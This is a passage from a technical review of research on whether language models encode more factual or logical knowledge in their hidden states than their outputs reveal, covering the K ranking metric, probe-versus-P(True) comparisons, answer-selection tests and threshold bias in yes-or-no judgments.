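| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3 |

The best-calibrated method was barely better than chance at telling correct from incorrect responses to the same question. The ranking measure also predicted which method would be most useful for choosing answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues weighted each response's vote by its confidence. Ten responses weighted by P(True) worked as well as an ordinary majority vote over 18.6 responses, while ten weighted by the written 0 or 1 worked only as well as a majority vote over 11.1.

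K differs slightly from this measure. Taubenfeld and colleagues pool same-question pairs across all questions, so a question with 15 correct responses out of 30 contributes 225 pairs, while a question with one correct response contributes 29. K gives every question equal weight. It also counts each distinct answer once, however often the model produces it, so "BMW" counts no more than "Stellantis" in the Volvo example.

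The difference between pooled and within-question results is also large for factual questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes on Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B with four sets of these questions. The within-question AUC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, and it was 0.07 to 0.24 below the pooled AUC on every set. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer.

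This result does not contradict the claim that probes can reveal hidden knowledge, because Xi and colleagues measured something slightly different. Their probe read the hidden state just before the model wrote its answer, and they trained it on correct and incorrect answers to all kinds of questions. Gekhman and colleagues' probe read the question together with a proposed answer, and they trained it mostly on questions the model could answer. But Xi and colleagues' result shows that a high pooled AUC is weak evidence that a probe can identify the right answer.

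### What K leaves out

K does not test related facts, such as whether the B58 is a bus or whether BMW makes an engine with the same name. If a model got those wrong, its high K would be more likely to come from the shared word "Volvo".

K also ignores answers of the wrong type, so a score could rank "#%", which is not the name of a city, above "Paris" and still have a K of 1. Gekhman and colleagues offer an extended definition that sets K_q to zero unless every plausible answer outscores every implausible one. They expect any reasonable score to meet this condition, but the probability of an answer probably would not. Every company in the world is a plausible answer to the Volvo question, and the full name of an obscure company may be less probable than a short string that names no company. Read literally, the extended definition would then give answer probability a K of zero on almost every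 question.

### How the candidates and ties affect K

A scorer that assigns random numbers has an average K of 0.5, so answer probability, with a K of 3/8, does worse than chance on the Volvo question. Percentage comparisons can make this baseline easy to miss. Gekhman and colleagues report an average relative gap of 40 percent between internal and external knowledge. A hypothetical rise in K from 0.60 to 0.84 is a 40 percent increase, but the part above chance more than triples, from 0.10 to 0.34.

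The chance level of K* depends on how many correct and wrong answers a question has. Random scores rank one correct answer above one wrong answer half the time, but they rank two correct answers above all of four wrong ones only one time in 15.

Easy wrong answers shrink the gap between P(True) and the probe. Suppose the Volvo list included 100 more companies that were as easy to reject as Stellantis. P(True) would rank 205 of the 208 pairs correctly and the probe would rank all of them correctly, so the gap would fall from 37.5 points to 1.4. If the list instead contained only "BMW" and "BMW Group" as wrong answers, P(True) would rank one of four pairs correctly, and the gap would grow to 75 points. In all three cases K* is 0 for P(True) and 1 for the probe, so K* is less sensitive to easy wrong answers.

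K* is more sensitive than K to grading errors, because a single wrong label can change it from 1 to 0, so Gekhman and colleagues use K as their main measure. But K also depends on the grader. If the grader had accepted only "Volvo Buses" and marked "Volvo" as wrong, P(True) would rank four of five pairs correctly and the gap would be 20 points.

Counting ties as failures has a smaller effect here. Giving half credit for the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" would raise the K of P(True) from 0.625 to 0.688. The rule matters more for scores that take only a few values. If a model could only answer yes or no when asked whether each candidate is correct, many pairs would tie, and its K could fall well below 0.5 even if it rarely ranked a wrong answer above a correct one.

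### The search for the best external score

The definition requires an internal score to beat every possible external one, but nobody can test them all. Gekhman and colleagues tested three: the probability of the answer, its length-normalised version and P(True). They also tried asking the model to write its confidence as a number, but this worked poorly in early experiments. They used a single type of probe for the internal score, reasoning that one example is enough to show hidden knowledge exists. This holds only if no external score does as well as the probe. The measured gap would grow with a better probe and could shrink or disappear with a better external score.

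External scores can also use far more information than the three in the study do. A model computes its next-token probabilities from its last hidden state, which in Gemma 2 9B contains 3,584 numbers. The probabilities cover about 256,000 tokens, so they usually contain enough information to reconstruct nearly all of that hidden state. A classifier trained on all these probabilities would count as external, although it could do almost everything a probe on the last layer can. The definition therefore separates internal from external scores less sharply than it seems, at least for the final layer.

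A trained external score would also make the comparison fairer, since the probe learns from labeled answers, unlike the three external scores. Training could help by combining several scores or finding a better prompt. Rescaling a single score could not improve its K, because the order of the answers would stay the same.

In later experiments, the probe's advantage depended on which external score it was compared with. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that most of a probe's advantage on logic problems disappeared when they compared the probe with the model's answer margin, the difference between its output scores for YES and NO. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared a probe with several external scores on medical questions. The probe's AUC was 0.13 to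 0.31 higher than that of a score based on the model's uncertainty about each token, and 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of a score based on agreement between sampled answers. It exceeded P(True)'s AUC by 0.05 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.04 for Gemma-3-4B. The two AUCs differed by at most 0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B and were equal for Llama-3-8B.

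## Hidden knowledge in three open models: the 1,000-answer experiment

Gekhman and colleagues tested their definition on about 1,700 questions and three open-weight models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They measured K, the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. On average, K was 40 percent higher for the probe than for the best external score. On 9 percent of questions, the probe gave its highest score to a correct answer that the model had not produced in 1,000 attempts. Both results depend on how the researchers collected the candidate answers and trained the probe.

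### Collecting the candidate answers

The questions cover four EntityQuestions relations: makers, record labels, authors and spouses. The researchers wanted questions that are hard to guess and have a single clear answer. They left out capitals because there are only about 200, and birthplaces because a town, a region and a country could all be right. They also left out people's children, since answering often depends on knowing whom the person married.

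For each model, they followed these steps:

1. Take 500 questions per relation, after removing duplicates, questions with several gold answers and questions that contain the gold answer.
2. Generate one answer with greedy decoding and 1,000 more by sampling at temperature 1.
3. Grade every answer.
4. Add the gold answer if the model did not produce it.
5. Score every candidate with the probe and three external scores: the answer's probability, its length-normalised probability and P(True).
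6. Calculate K for each score and average it over the questions.

More samples would have produced few new answers that the model was at all likely to give. For Mistral's answers about authors, the last 200 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found.

The samples did not include the gold answer for 64 percent of questions. The model gave no correct answer on 56 percent of all questions, and on the other 8 percent or so it gave the right answer in another form, such as "Volvo" for "Volvo Buses".

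The researchers dropped the roughly 8 percent of questions on which every sampled answer was correct, because there were no wrong answers to compare with the correct ones. They could have set K to 1 for these questions, which would have made the gap slightly smaller. For example, if K averaged 0.60 for the best external score and 0.84 for the probe, including these questions would raise the averages to 0.63 and 0.85 and reduce the relative gap from 40 to 35 percent.

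### Checking the grader

The grader was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a larger model than those tested and from a different family. The researchers prompted it to grade in steps. For marriage questions, it had to confirm that the gold answer named a person, confirm that the proposed answer did too, decide whether they were the same person, and double-check the result. If the last check failed, the researchers removed the whole question.

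They also labeled 1,080 answers by hand, half of which the grader had accepted and half of which it had rejected. They estimate that the share of accepted answers that were actually correct ranged from 90.8 percent for manufacturers to 100 percent for record labels. They found no grading mistakes among the 540 rejected answers.

Despite that second result, the grader may have wrongly rejected some correct answers, because it rejected so many in total. For marriage questions alone it rejected 311,324, or more than 200 per question for each model. Finding no mistakes among 540 answers doesn't rule out a true error rate of up to about half a percent, which would mean about one wrongly rejected answer per question for each model. The real rate is probably much lower, since most of the rejected answers must name somebody else. But even a few such mistakes would matter, because a question could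 then count as one the model never answered correctly, even though it had.

### Training the probe on questions the model can answer

The probe needs examples of correct and incorrect answers, and Gekhman and colleagues saw a risk in each of the usual ways to get them. One way is to pair gold answers with made-up wrong ones. The model usually assigns the made-up answers a low probability, so the probe may learn to recognise probable answers instead of correct ones. The other way is to use whatever answers the model gives, but the probe may then learn which questions the model can answer. Cheang and colleagues found that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling anything, which makes this second risk more plausible.

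The researchers therefore wanted one correct and one wrong answer to the same question, and only from questions the model knew:

| | Model knows the answer | Model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | in the training set | left out |
| Wrong answer | in the training set | left out |

The researchers could not directly tell which questions a model knew the answer to, so they used those for which greedy decoding gave exactly the gold answer. They paired each question with a wrong answer picked at random from 200 samples at temperature 2. This produced 2,000 training questions per model, 500 for each relation, none of which appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that no person in a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa.

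The researchers trained a linear probe on each layer and kept the probe that did best on about 200 separate questions. Training on 1,000 questions worked nearly as well as on 2,000. This suggests that the probe picked up a general pattern, though that pattern could be a shortcut.

Their probe could still have learned to favour probable answers, because the correct answer in every training pair came from greedy decoding and was usually the more probable of the two. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of multiple-choice answers, always labeling the right answer as correct. When the right answers in the training pairs were the more probable ones, the probes later chose answers better than a baseline that used the average log-probability of each answer's tokens, but they did worse than the baseline when the right answers were less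 probable. Even probes trained only to separate more probable wrong answers from less probable ones beat the baseline on two sets of questions.

Yu and colleagues conclude that such probes follow the total probability a model gives to an answer across all its wordings. That conclusion cannot explain why the probe in *Inside-Out* sometimes ranked a never-sampled answer first. If a correct answer never appears in 1,000 samples, the total probability of its wordings is probably well below 1 percent, so a probe that followed this total would rank the answer near the bottom.

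It is harder to rule out that the probe benefited from a difference in style between correct and wrong answers. The correct training answers matched the database's spelling exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which can produce odd strings. In the test, the added gold answer also had the database's spelling and was compared with the model's raw samples. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would help show how much the probe could have gained by giving higher scores to well-formed names.

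### The size of the gap

With three models and four relations, there were 12 comparisons. The probe had a higher K than every external score in all 12, and each difference was statistically significant. The same was true of K*, which counts a question only if every pair is in the right order. P(True) was the best external score throughout.

The average relative gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. The overall average of 40 percent implies about 49 percent for Mistral. Llama's gap was small because P(True) worked well for it. The probe's advantage over the other two external scores was much larger.

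A relative gap is the difference between the two values of K, divided by the external value. The table compares it with the absolute gap for the Volvo question and two invented models.

| | Best external K | Probe's K | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo question | 0.625 | 1.00 | 37.5 | 60 |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 20 | 40 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 20 | 25 |

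Models A and B have the same absolute gap, but A's relative gap is larger because its external score is worse. Because K cannot exceed 1, Model B's relative gap could not be above 25 percent. Likewise, Gemma's average gap of 57 percent means its best external K was below 0.64 for at least one relation. Random scores would give 0.50. Gemma may therefore have a large relative gap mainly because it is bad at judging proposed answers, rather than because it encodes more facts than Llama.

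The prompts also differed. The prompt for Llama and Mistral urged them to try their best but allowed them to answer "None" if they had to. Gemma's prompt was shorter and did not mention this option. The researchers changed it because the original did not work well enough for Gemma, but the change makes the three models harder to compare.

### Correct answers that never appeared

Gekhman and colleagues compared K* with and without the gold answer to see what difference adding it made. If a model had produced no correct answer, they set K* without the gold answer to zero. They then added the gold answer and checked whether it outscored every wrong answer.

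When answers were scored by their probability, adding the gold answer never raised the average K*, because an answer that does not appear in 1,000 samples almost always has a lower probability than the wrong answers that do. In some cases the average fell, because the model had produced another form of the right answer and ranked it above every wrong one, but ranked the gold answer below at least one of them. When the probe scored the answers, adding the gold answer raised the average K* in all 12 comparisons.

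The researchers report two figures for this effect. On 9 percent of questions, the probe scored the gold answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never produced it. The stricter figure of 7.2 percent counts only questions that meet three conditions:

- none of the 1,000 samples was correct
- the gold answer had a probability below 0.01
- the probe ranked every pair correctly

The second condition should exclude almost nothing, since an answer with a probability of 0.01 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. The 9 percent may be higher because it also includes questions that the model answered correctly in another form, as it did with "Volvo".

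Luck is unlikely to explain the 7.2 percent. These cases make up about 13 percent of the questions on which the model never gave a correct answer. With 200 wrong candidates, random scores would rank the gold answer first only about 0.5 percent of the time. Some questions probably have far fewer wrong candidates, which makes ranking first by chance more likely, but such questions would have to be very common to explain the whole result.

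The researchers describe these as facts that the model knows perfectly but practically never says. "Perfectly" here means only that the probe ranked the gold answer above the wrong answers on the list. For a marriage question, the list might contain 200 names, while the definition covers every person in the world. The researchers also say that the probe would be guaranteed to choose these answers if the model produced them. That claim is too strong, because finding an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes about 10,000 samples on average, and those samples would also include new wrong answers, some of which the probe might prefer.

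### Using the probe to choose an answer

If the probe can identify correct answers, it should also help a model answer questions. The researchers tested this by having each method choose one answer from the 1,000 samples. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
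| Random choice | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Most common answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, gold answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect selector | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, a relative improvement of 12 percent but only 2.5 points. It beat choosing the most probable answer by 1.4 points. The table omits P(True), the best external score, so it does not show whether the probe chose answers better than P(True) did.

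The perfect selector picks a correct answer whenever the model produced one, which happened on 44.3 percent of questions. On nearly half of these, the probe selected a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the model may have guessed some of the correct answers. This is plausible, because 1,000 attempts give the model many chances to guess correctly, even on hard questions. But the probe may also have failed on facts that the model encodes.

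Adding the gold answer raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0 percent. A real system could not do this without already knowing the answer. The extra 8.3 points are an estimate of the accuracy a model loses by never producing answers that the probe would choose.

Gemma had the largest relative gap in K but gained the least accuracy when the probe chose its answers. Its accuracy rose by 1.0 point over greedy decoding, compared with 3.3 for Llama, which had the smallest gap. K counts every correctly ranked pair, including pairs far down the list, while choosing an answer depends only on which candidate ranks first. A large gap in K therefore does not guarantee a large gain in accuracy.

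### Earlier and later selection tests

Orgad and colleagues had run a smaller test of this kind in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They sampled 30 answers per question at temperature 1 and chose the one with the highest score from a probe trained to detect errors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA, whose questions these models answer correctly much more often than those in *Inside-Out*.

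| Model | Greedy decoding | Most common answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 65 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63 | 67 | 71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66 | 68 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69 | 71 | 73 |

Choosing answers with the probe was more accurate than choosing the most common answer for the two instruction-tuned models, but not for the two base models. The probe helped most on questions that a model usually got wrong. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once. The probe chose "Blaenavon". On questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but was right at least once, the probe's choice was correct 53 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for greedy decoding.

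Results for this group make the probe look better than it is overall, because the most common answer is wrong on every question in the group. On questions that the model got right at least half the time but not always, the probe's choice was correct 89 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the most common answer. The probe therefore chose some rare correct answers but also rejected some common correct ones.

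In 2026, Xi and colleagues found almost no benefit from using a probe to choose among 32 sampled answers per question from two newer models that reason before answering. On EntityQuestions, the probe's choice was correct 31.5 percent of the time for Qwen3-14B, compared with 30.6 percent for the most common answer and 44.7 percent for a perfect selector. For Ministral-3-8B, the figures were 23.1, 23.7 and 36.3 percent. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, was not consistently better than the linear one at predicting which answers were correct.

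This is not a replication of *Inside-Out*, which trained its probe on a different hidden state and only on questions the model could answer. Training both types of probe on the same model would show whether restricting the training set to known questions accounts for the difference in results.

### Does the design favour the probe?

Wrong answers sampled from the model are hard to rank below the right one with any score, but especially with answer probability. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, and the right one is the model's 51st most probable answer. It outranks 949 of the 999 wrong companies, so answer probability has a K of 0.95 over the full list. If the samples contain only the 50 companies ranked above it, and the researchers then add the right one, K is zero because the list contains only wrong answers that this score ranks too high. Sampling lowers K less for the probe and P(True),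 to the extent that their rankings differ from answer probability's.

The researchers sample wrong answers from the model because random ones would be too easy. They add the gold answer because the samples may not contain a correct one. These reasons justify using hard candidates, but not choosing them by one of the scores under test. A fairer list could also include wrong answers that the probe or P(True) ranks highly, taken from a large set of real companies or people.

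This bias probably contributes little to the 40 percent gap between the probe and P(True). It matters more for claims about answer probability, which can almost never reach a K* of 1 on the 56 percent of questions with no correct sample, regardless of the model's knowledge.

The probe also learned from 2,000 questions, and the researchers could choose the best of dozens of layers, while the external scores had no training or comparable search. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training set, so it could not memorise the answers, but it could still learn how correct answers to these four types of question tend to look. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, described earlier, compared hidden states with a trained baseline and reported four gains, but only one, for Llama on multiple-choice questions, was clearly above the study's stricter threshold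 of 0.02 in AUC. That study pooled answers to different questions, so its gains are not directly comparable with gaps in K.

The researchers also compared only three external scores, and they used a single prompt for P(True), with "correct" always as option A. Reversing the options or averaging over several prompts might have raised the K for P(True) and narrowed the gap.

Their definition averages K over every wording of a question, but the experiment used only one. They explain that the work already took a lot of computation, since each question required 1,000 samples, a grade for each answer and several scores. Using more wordings might improve P(True)'s results on awkwardly phrased questions, such as "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", or it might show that the probe's ranking is also unstable.

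### Larger models

The amount of computation required is also why the researchers tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Later studies have used larger models, but with different methods. Gekhman and colleagues included Qwen3-32B and Gemini-2.5-Pro in their 2026 study of reasoning, but they trained no probe, so they did not compare internal with external scores. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) did train probes on Qwen3-32B, but to test whether another model's hidden states predict Qwen3-32B's correctness as well as its own do.

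*LUMOS* is closer to the original method. It trains a probe on one correct and one wrong answer per question, taking the wrong one from the model's own samples where possible. However, it does not limit training to questions the model knows, and it reports only the average probe score of correct answers. A probe that gave 0.9 to every answer, right or wrong, would do well on that measure but have a K of zero.

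None of these studies repeats the full comparison of internal and external rankings on a larger model, so it is unclear whether the gap shrinks as models improve. Llama's result is one reason to think it might, since a model that is better at judging proposed answers has a higher external K, which leaves less room for a probe to improve on it.

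## A model that always says yes: ranking, thresholds and the measured gap

A model can seem unable to judge proposed answers when the only problem is how its scores are converted into a yes or no. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from a list of premises. The model answered YES every time, and half the conclusions were valid, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent. Yet its output scores for YES and NO, with no probe or training, distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe on its hidden states reached 0.964, which suggests much less hidden knowledge when compared with the output scores than when compared with the YES answers.

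The problems used 30 logical structures, each written in 20 subject areas. For every valid conclusion, a language model wrote an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning. Most of these changes reversed a claim, and a few swapped two things mentioned in the conclusion. The researchers trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each of the 30 had been the test structure.

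Reversing the order of the options changed nothing, so the order did not cause the constant YES. The researchers also negated the question on some problems, which made YES the right answer for invalid conclusions. Accuracy fell to 38 percent. The model still answered YES most of the time, and 32 of its 40 NO answers were wrong because they were about invalid conclusions.

### Moving one threshold

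The measure that reached 0.887 is the answer margin:

margin = output score for YES − output score for NO

The output scores are the raw numbers that a model converts to probabilities, so the margin is also the natural logarithm of P(YES) ÷ P(NO). The two words are equally likely at a margin of 0, and YES is about 19 times as likely as NO at 2.93. If the output is limited to these two words, greedy decoding gives YES whenever the margin is above 0.

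For Qwen3-0.6B, all 1,200 margins were above zero. Their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even an unusually low margin produced a YES. Valid conclusions still tended to have higher margins than invalid ones. The table illustrates this with four invented margins.

| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 3.9 | YES | YES |
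| 2 | yes | 3.1 | YES | YES |
| 3 | no | 3.3 | YES | YES |
| 4 | no | 2.2 | YES | NO |

Moving the threshold raises the number of right answers from two to three. The AUC stays at 0.75 because three of the four valid–invalid pairs are in the right order wherever the threshold is.

Villuri and colleagues again held out each of the 30 structures in turn, fitting a threshold on the other 29 and applying it to the one held out. The fitted thresholds averaged 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50.0 to 81.0 percent. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no labels, although it relies on knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

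No threshold could have done much better. The average margins of valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 within-group standard deviations apart. If both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, the best threshold is halfway between the averages and puts about 80.5 percent of each group on the correct side. A gap of 1.72 also implies an AUC of 0.888, almost exactly the measured value. Along the probe's direction, the averages were 2.28 standard deviations apart, so the probe had some information that the margin lacked.

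Psychologists make the same distinction in signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates two cases, and the criterion is where the threshold is set. AUC measures only sensitivity. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, points out that two models with the same AUC can therefore need different fixes.

### Label bias

Researchers knew about misplaced thresholds before they applied the idea to hidden knowledge. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with a few labelled examples in the prompt. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and words that are common in ordinary text. Reversing the order of two examples cut the accuracy of one version of GPT-3 from 88.5 to 51.3 percent.

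The combined effect was usually a simple shift in the output. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a probability above 0.5 of being positive. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made its classifications 94 percent accurate.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift without labeled data by replacing the review with "N/A", which should favour neither label. GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8 percent. Like the prior-corrected score described earlier, their method divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A", so a review with 60 percent for "positive" would count as negative. The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

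It hardly helped Qwen3-0.6B, which reached 55.9 percent. The estimated offset varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder, so meaningless inputs predicted the margins of real conclusions poorly. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a later method that uses random words from the task's texts instead of placeholders.

Models can also lean towards no. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared yes-or-no questions with neutral versions that offered options A and B. In English, the yes-or-no wording increased the number of negative answers by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme leanings towards both yes and no among current models.

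A model can also lean towards one answer for several reasons. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) explains that a single "yes" combines the model's verdict with any preference for the word "yes" and for whichever option comes first. Villuri and colleagues reversed the question, which helps to separate the verdict from a preference for a word.

### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to choose between three explanations.

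| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | high | high | moving the threshold |
| Information the readout misses | about 0.5 | high | using the hidden states |
| Nothing to find | low | about as low | neither |

The second case is possible because the margin is a single weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, and those numbers may separate valid from invalid conclusions in a way that this sum does not capture. "Nothing to find" means only that a linear probe found nothing more than the margin did.

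The logic problems mostly fit the first diagnosis. The probe's AUC was 0.464 above chance and the margin's was 0.387 above, or 83 percent as much. The readout missed the remaining 0.076 (calculated from unrounded values).

A second task tested whether the method would find a gap on every task. An ant starts at a fixed point and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model judges a proposed final position. Each wrong position was the right answer to another problem with the same number of moves, so a probe given only the proposed position did no better than chance (AUC 0.500). Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

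| Task | Margin | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Maze, 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Maze, 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the longer mazes, the probe detected almost no signal. On the shorter ones, it detected a modest signal and scored about 0.12 higher than the margin, a larger difference than on the logic problems. The margin had less than half of the probe's advantage over chance, so it missed most of the signal when the wording of the candidates offered no help. A larger model with 1.7 billion parameters fitted the first diagnosis better. Its margin reached 0.799, and a new threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5 to 70.9 percent.

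The margin can also rank the answers backwards, a fourth possibility that the table of diagnoses leaves out. When Villuri and colleagues asked for "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning that invalid conclusions almost always ranked above valid ones. Swapping the two answers would correct the ranking, but changing the threshold would not.

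Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found the same reversal in ordinary yes-or-no judgments and argues that a threshold cannot explain it. Six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often ranked them the wrong way round. Laubrock also tested true and false statements, some negated. Probes identified the true ones almost perfectly in every model, but several models used that information in their answers only after post-training. This result is closer to the second diagnosis, and it concerns facts rather than logic problems.

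### Prompts, examples and model size

If accuracy depends mainly on the offset, changing the prompt should affect accuracy by moving the margins up or down. Villuri and colleagues tested 120 combinations of five models, three phrasings, four pairs of answer words and two option orders. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance.

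Some of this correlation is arithmetic. When nearly all margins are on one side of zero, the model gives nearly the same answer to everything, so it must score about 50 percent on a balanced test. The ranking usually changed less than accuracy did, which is more informative. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy varied from 87 to 92 percent, while its margin's AUC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968. SmolLM2-1.7B was an exception. Its margin's AUC varied from 0.60 to 0.82, about as widely as its accuracy, which ranged from 50 to 71 percent.

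A threshold fitted to one phrasing also worked less well for another. Accuracy was 77 to 83 percent when the two phrasings had similar offsets, and 63 to 75 percent when their offsets differed by two standard deviations.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as fitting a threshold. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose from 50.0 to 81.9 percent, but the margin's AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore seem to have mostly shifted the margins rather than taught the model logic, though the order of the conclusions also changed somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the old and new margins. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2 percent, more than any threshold on the original margins could give.

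The table shows what happened in larger Qwen3 models, with accuracy in percent.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy, choice of YES or NO | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |

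The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free text because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. That failure is unrelated to the threshold or to what the model can work out.

The difference between probe and margin nearly disappears at 8B, where its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.0001 to 0.0189. But both scores are close to 1, which leaves little room for a difference. Harder problems would better test whether the gap shrinks with size. The probe was right on 63.4 percent of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model judged wrongly.

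Villuri and colleagues conclude that the offset arises in the pretraining of small models and that scale removes it. Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before post-training, and the 4B version had almost none. Evidence from more models does not support a general rule. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters whether it was wise to use a particular tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They could locate the threshold precisely in 21 models that answered without reasoning, and 18 of those answered yes too rarely. Of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one leaned towards yes and the other towards no.

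### What the visible answer gives away

Most probing studies have a model write an answer and then try to predict whether that answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues tested this approach by having models write conclusions instead of judging them. They compared probes with a simple classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. The table gives the AUC on logical structures that were not in the training data.

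| How answers were labeled | Ten text features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Two language-model judges, strict (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Two language-model judges, lenient (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The text features did so well because the models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion. Combining them with the hidden states did not improve the predictions. The researchers also tried to predict correctness before the model began to answer. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe.

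Keyword labeling is also more likely to mark an answer correct when it contains more of the expected words, even if the answer is wrong. Hidden states reflect the length and wording of an answer, so a probe can predict the keyword label without any information about correctness. Testing on new structures does not expose the error, because the same faulty rule labels the test answers. When the judges replaced the keyword rule, the share of answers counted as correct fell from 15.7 to 5.5 percent.

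*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a similar effect on factual questions. One method predicted errors from the probabilities of an answer's tokens. For a Mistral model on Natural Questions, its AUC was 0.852 when answers were graded by word overlap, but 0.584 when they were graded by a language model. Simple measures of answer length rivalled much more complicated methods.

An invalid conclusion can sound odd even without the premises, which weakens the logic test. A probe given only the conclusion reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. The difference was larger for conclusions that swapped who did what, where the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. These conclusions are better evidence that the model was checking the logic, but there were only 46 of them.

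Villuri and colleagues argue that their writing test reproduces published probing results without using hidden states. The test reproduces the pattern on logic problems that the models nearly always got wrong, not on the factual datasets used in the probing studies. A short answer, such as a person's name, has fewer visible signs of failure than an unfinished sentence.

In other studies, simple features explained much less. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a response is supported by its source documents. Response length alone had an AUC of 0.664, and comparing only responses of similar length lowered the probe's AUC from 0.894 to 0.881. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested whether a probe could tell known from unknown questions before the model answered. The probes reached 0.890 to 0.953 on three models, while question length and the subject's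 popularity each reached at most 0.60. Both studies checked one feature at a time, so a classifier with ten features might have done better than any single feature did.

### Why a threshold cannot explain a gap in K

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. They include the 40 percent gap from *Inside-Out* in that earlier work, but a misplaced threshold cannot explain that gap. K depends only on how the scores rank the answers to each question, so adding a constant to all the scores for a question doesn't change K, even if the constant differs between questions. In the Volvo example, raising the threshold for P(True) from 0.5 to 0.95 would reject "BMW" but also "Volvo", and K would stay at 5/8.

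Gekhman and colleagues had in fact already compared their probe with an answer margin. They calculated P(True) from only two options, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, which makes it a function of the difference between the two output scores:

P(True) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−margin)), where margin = output score for A − output score for B
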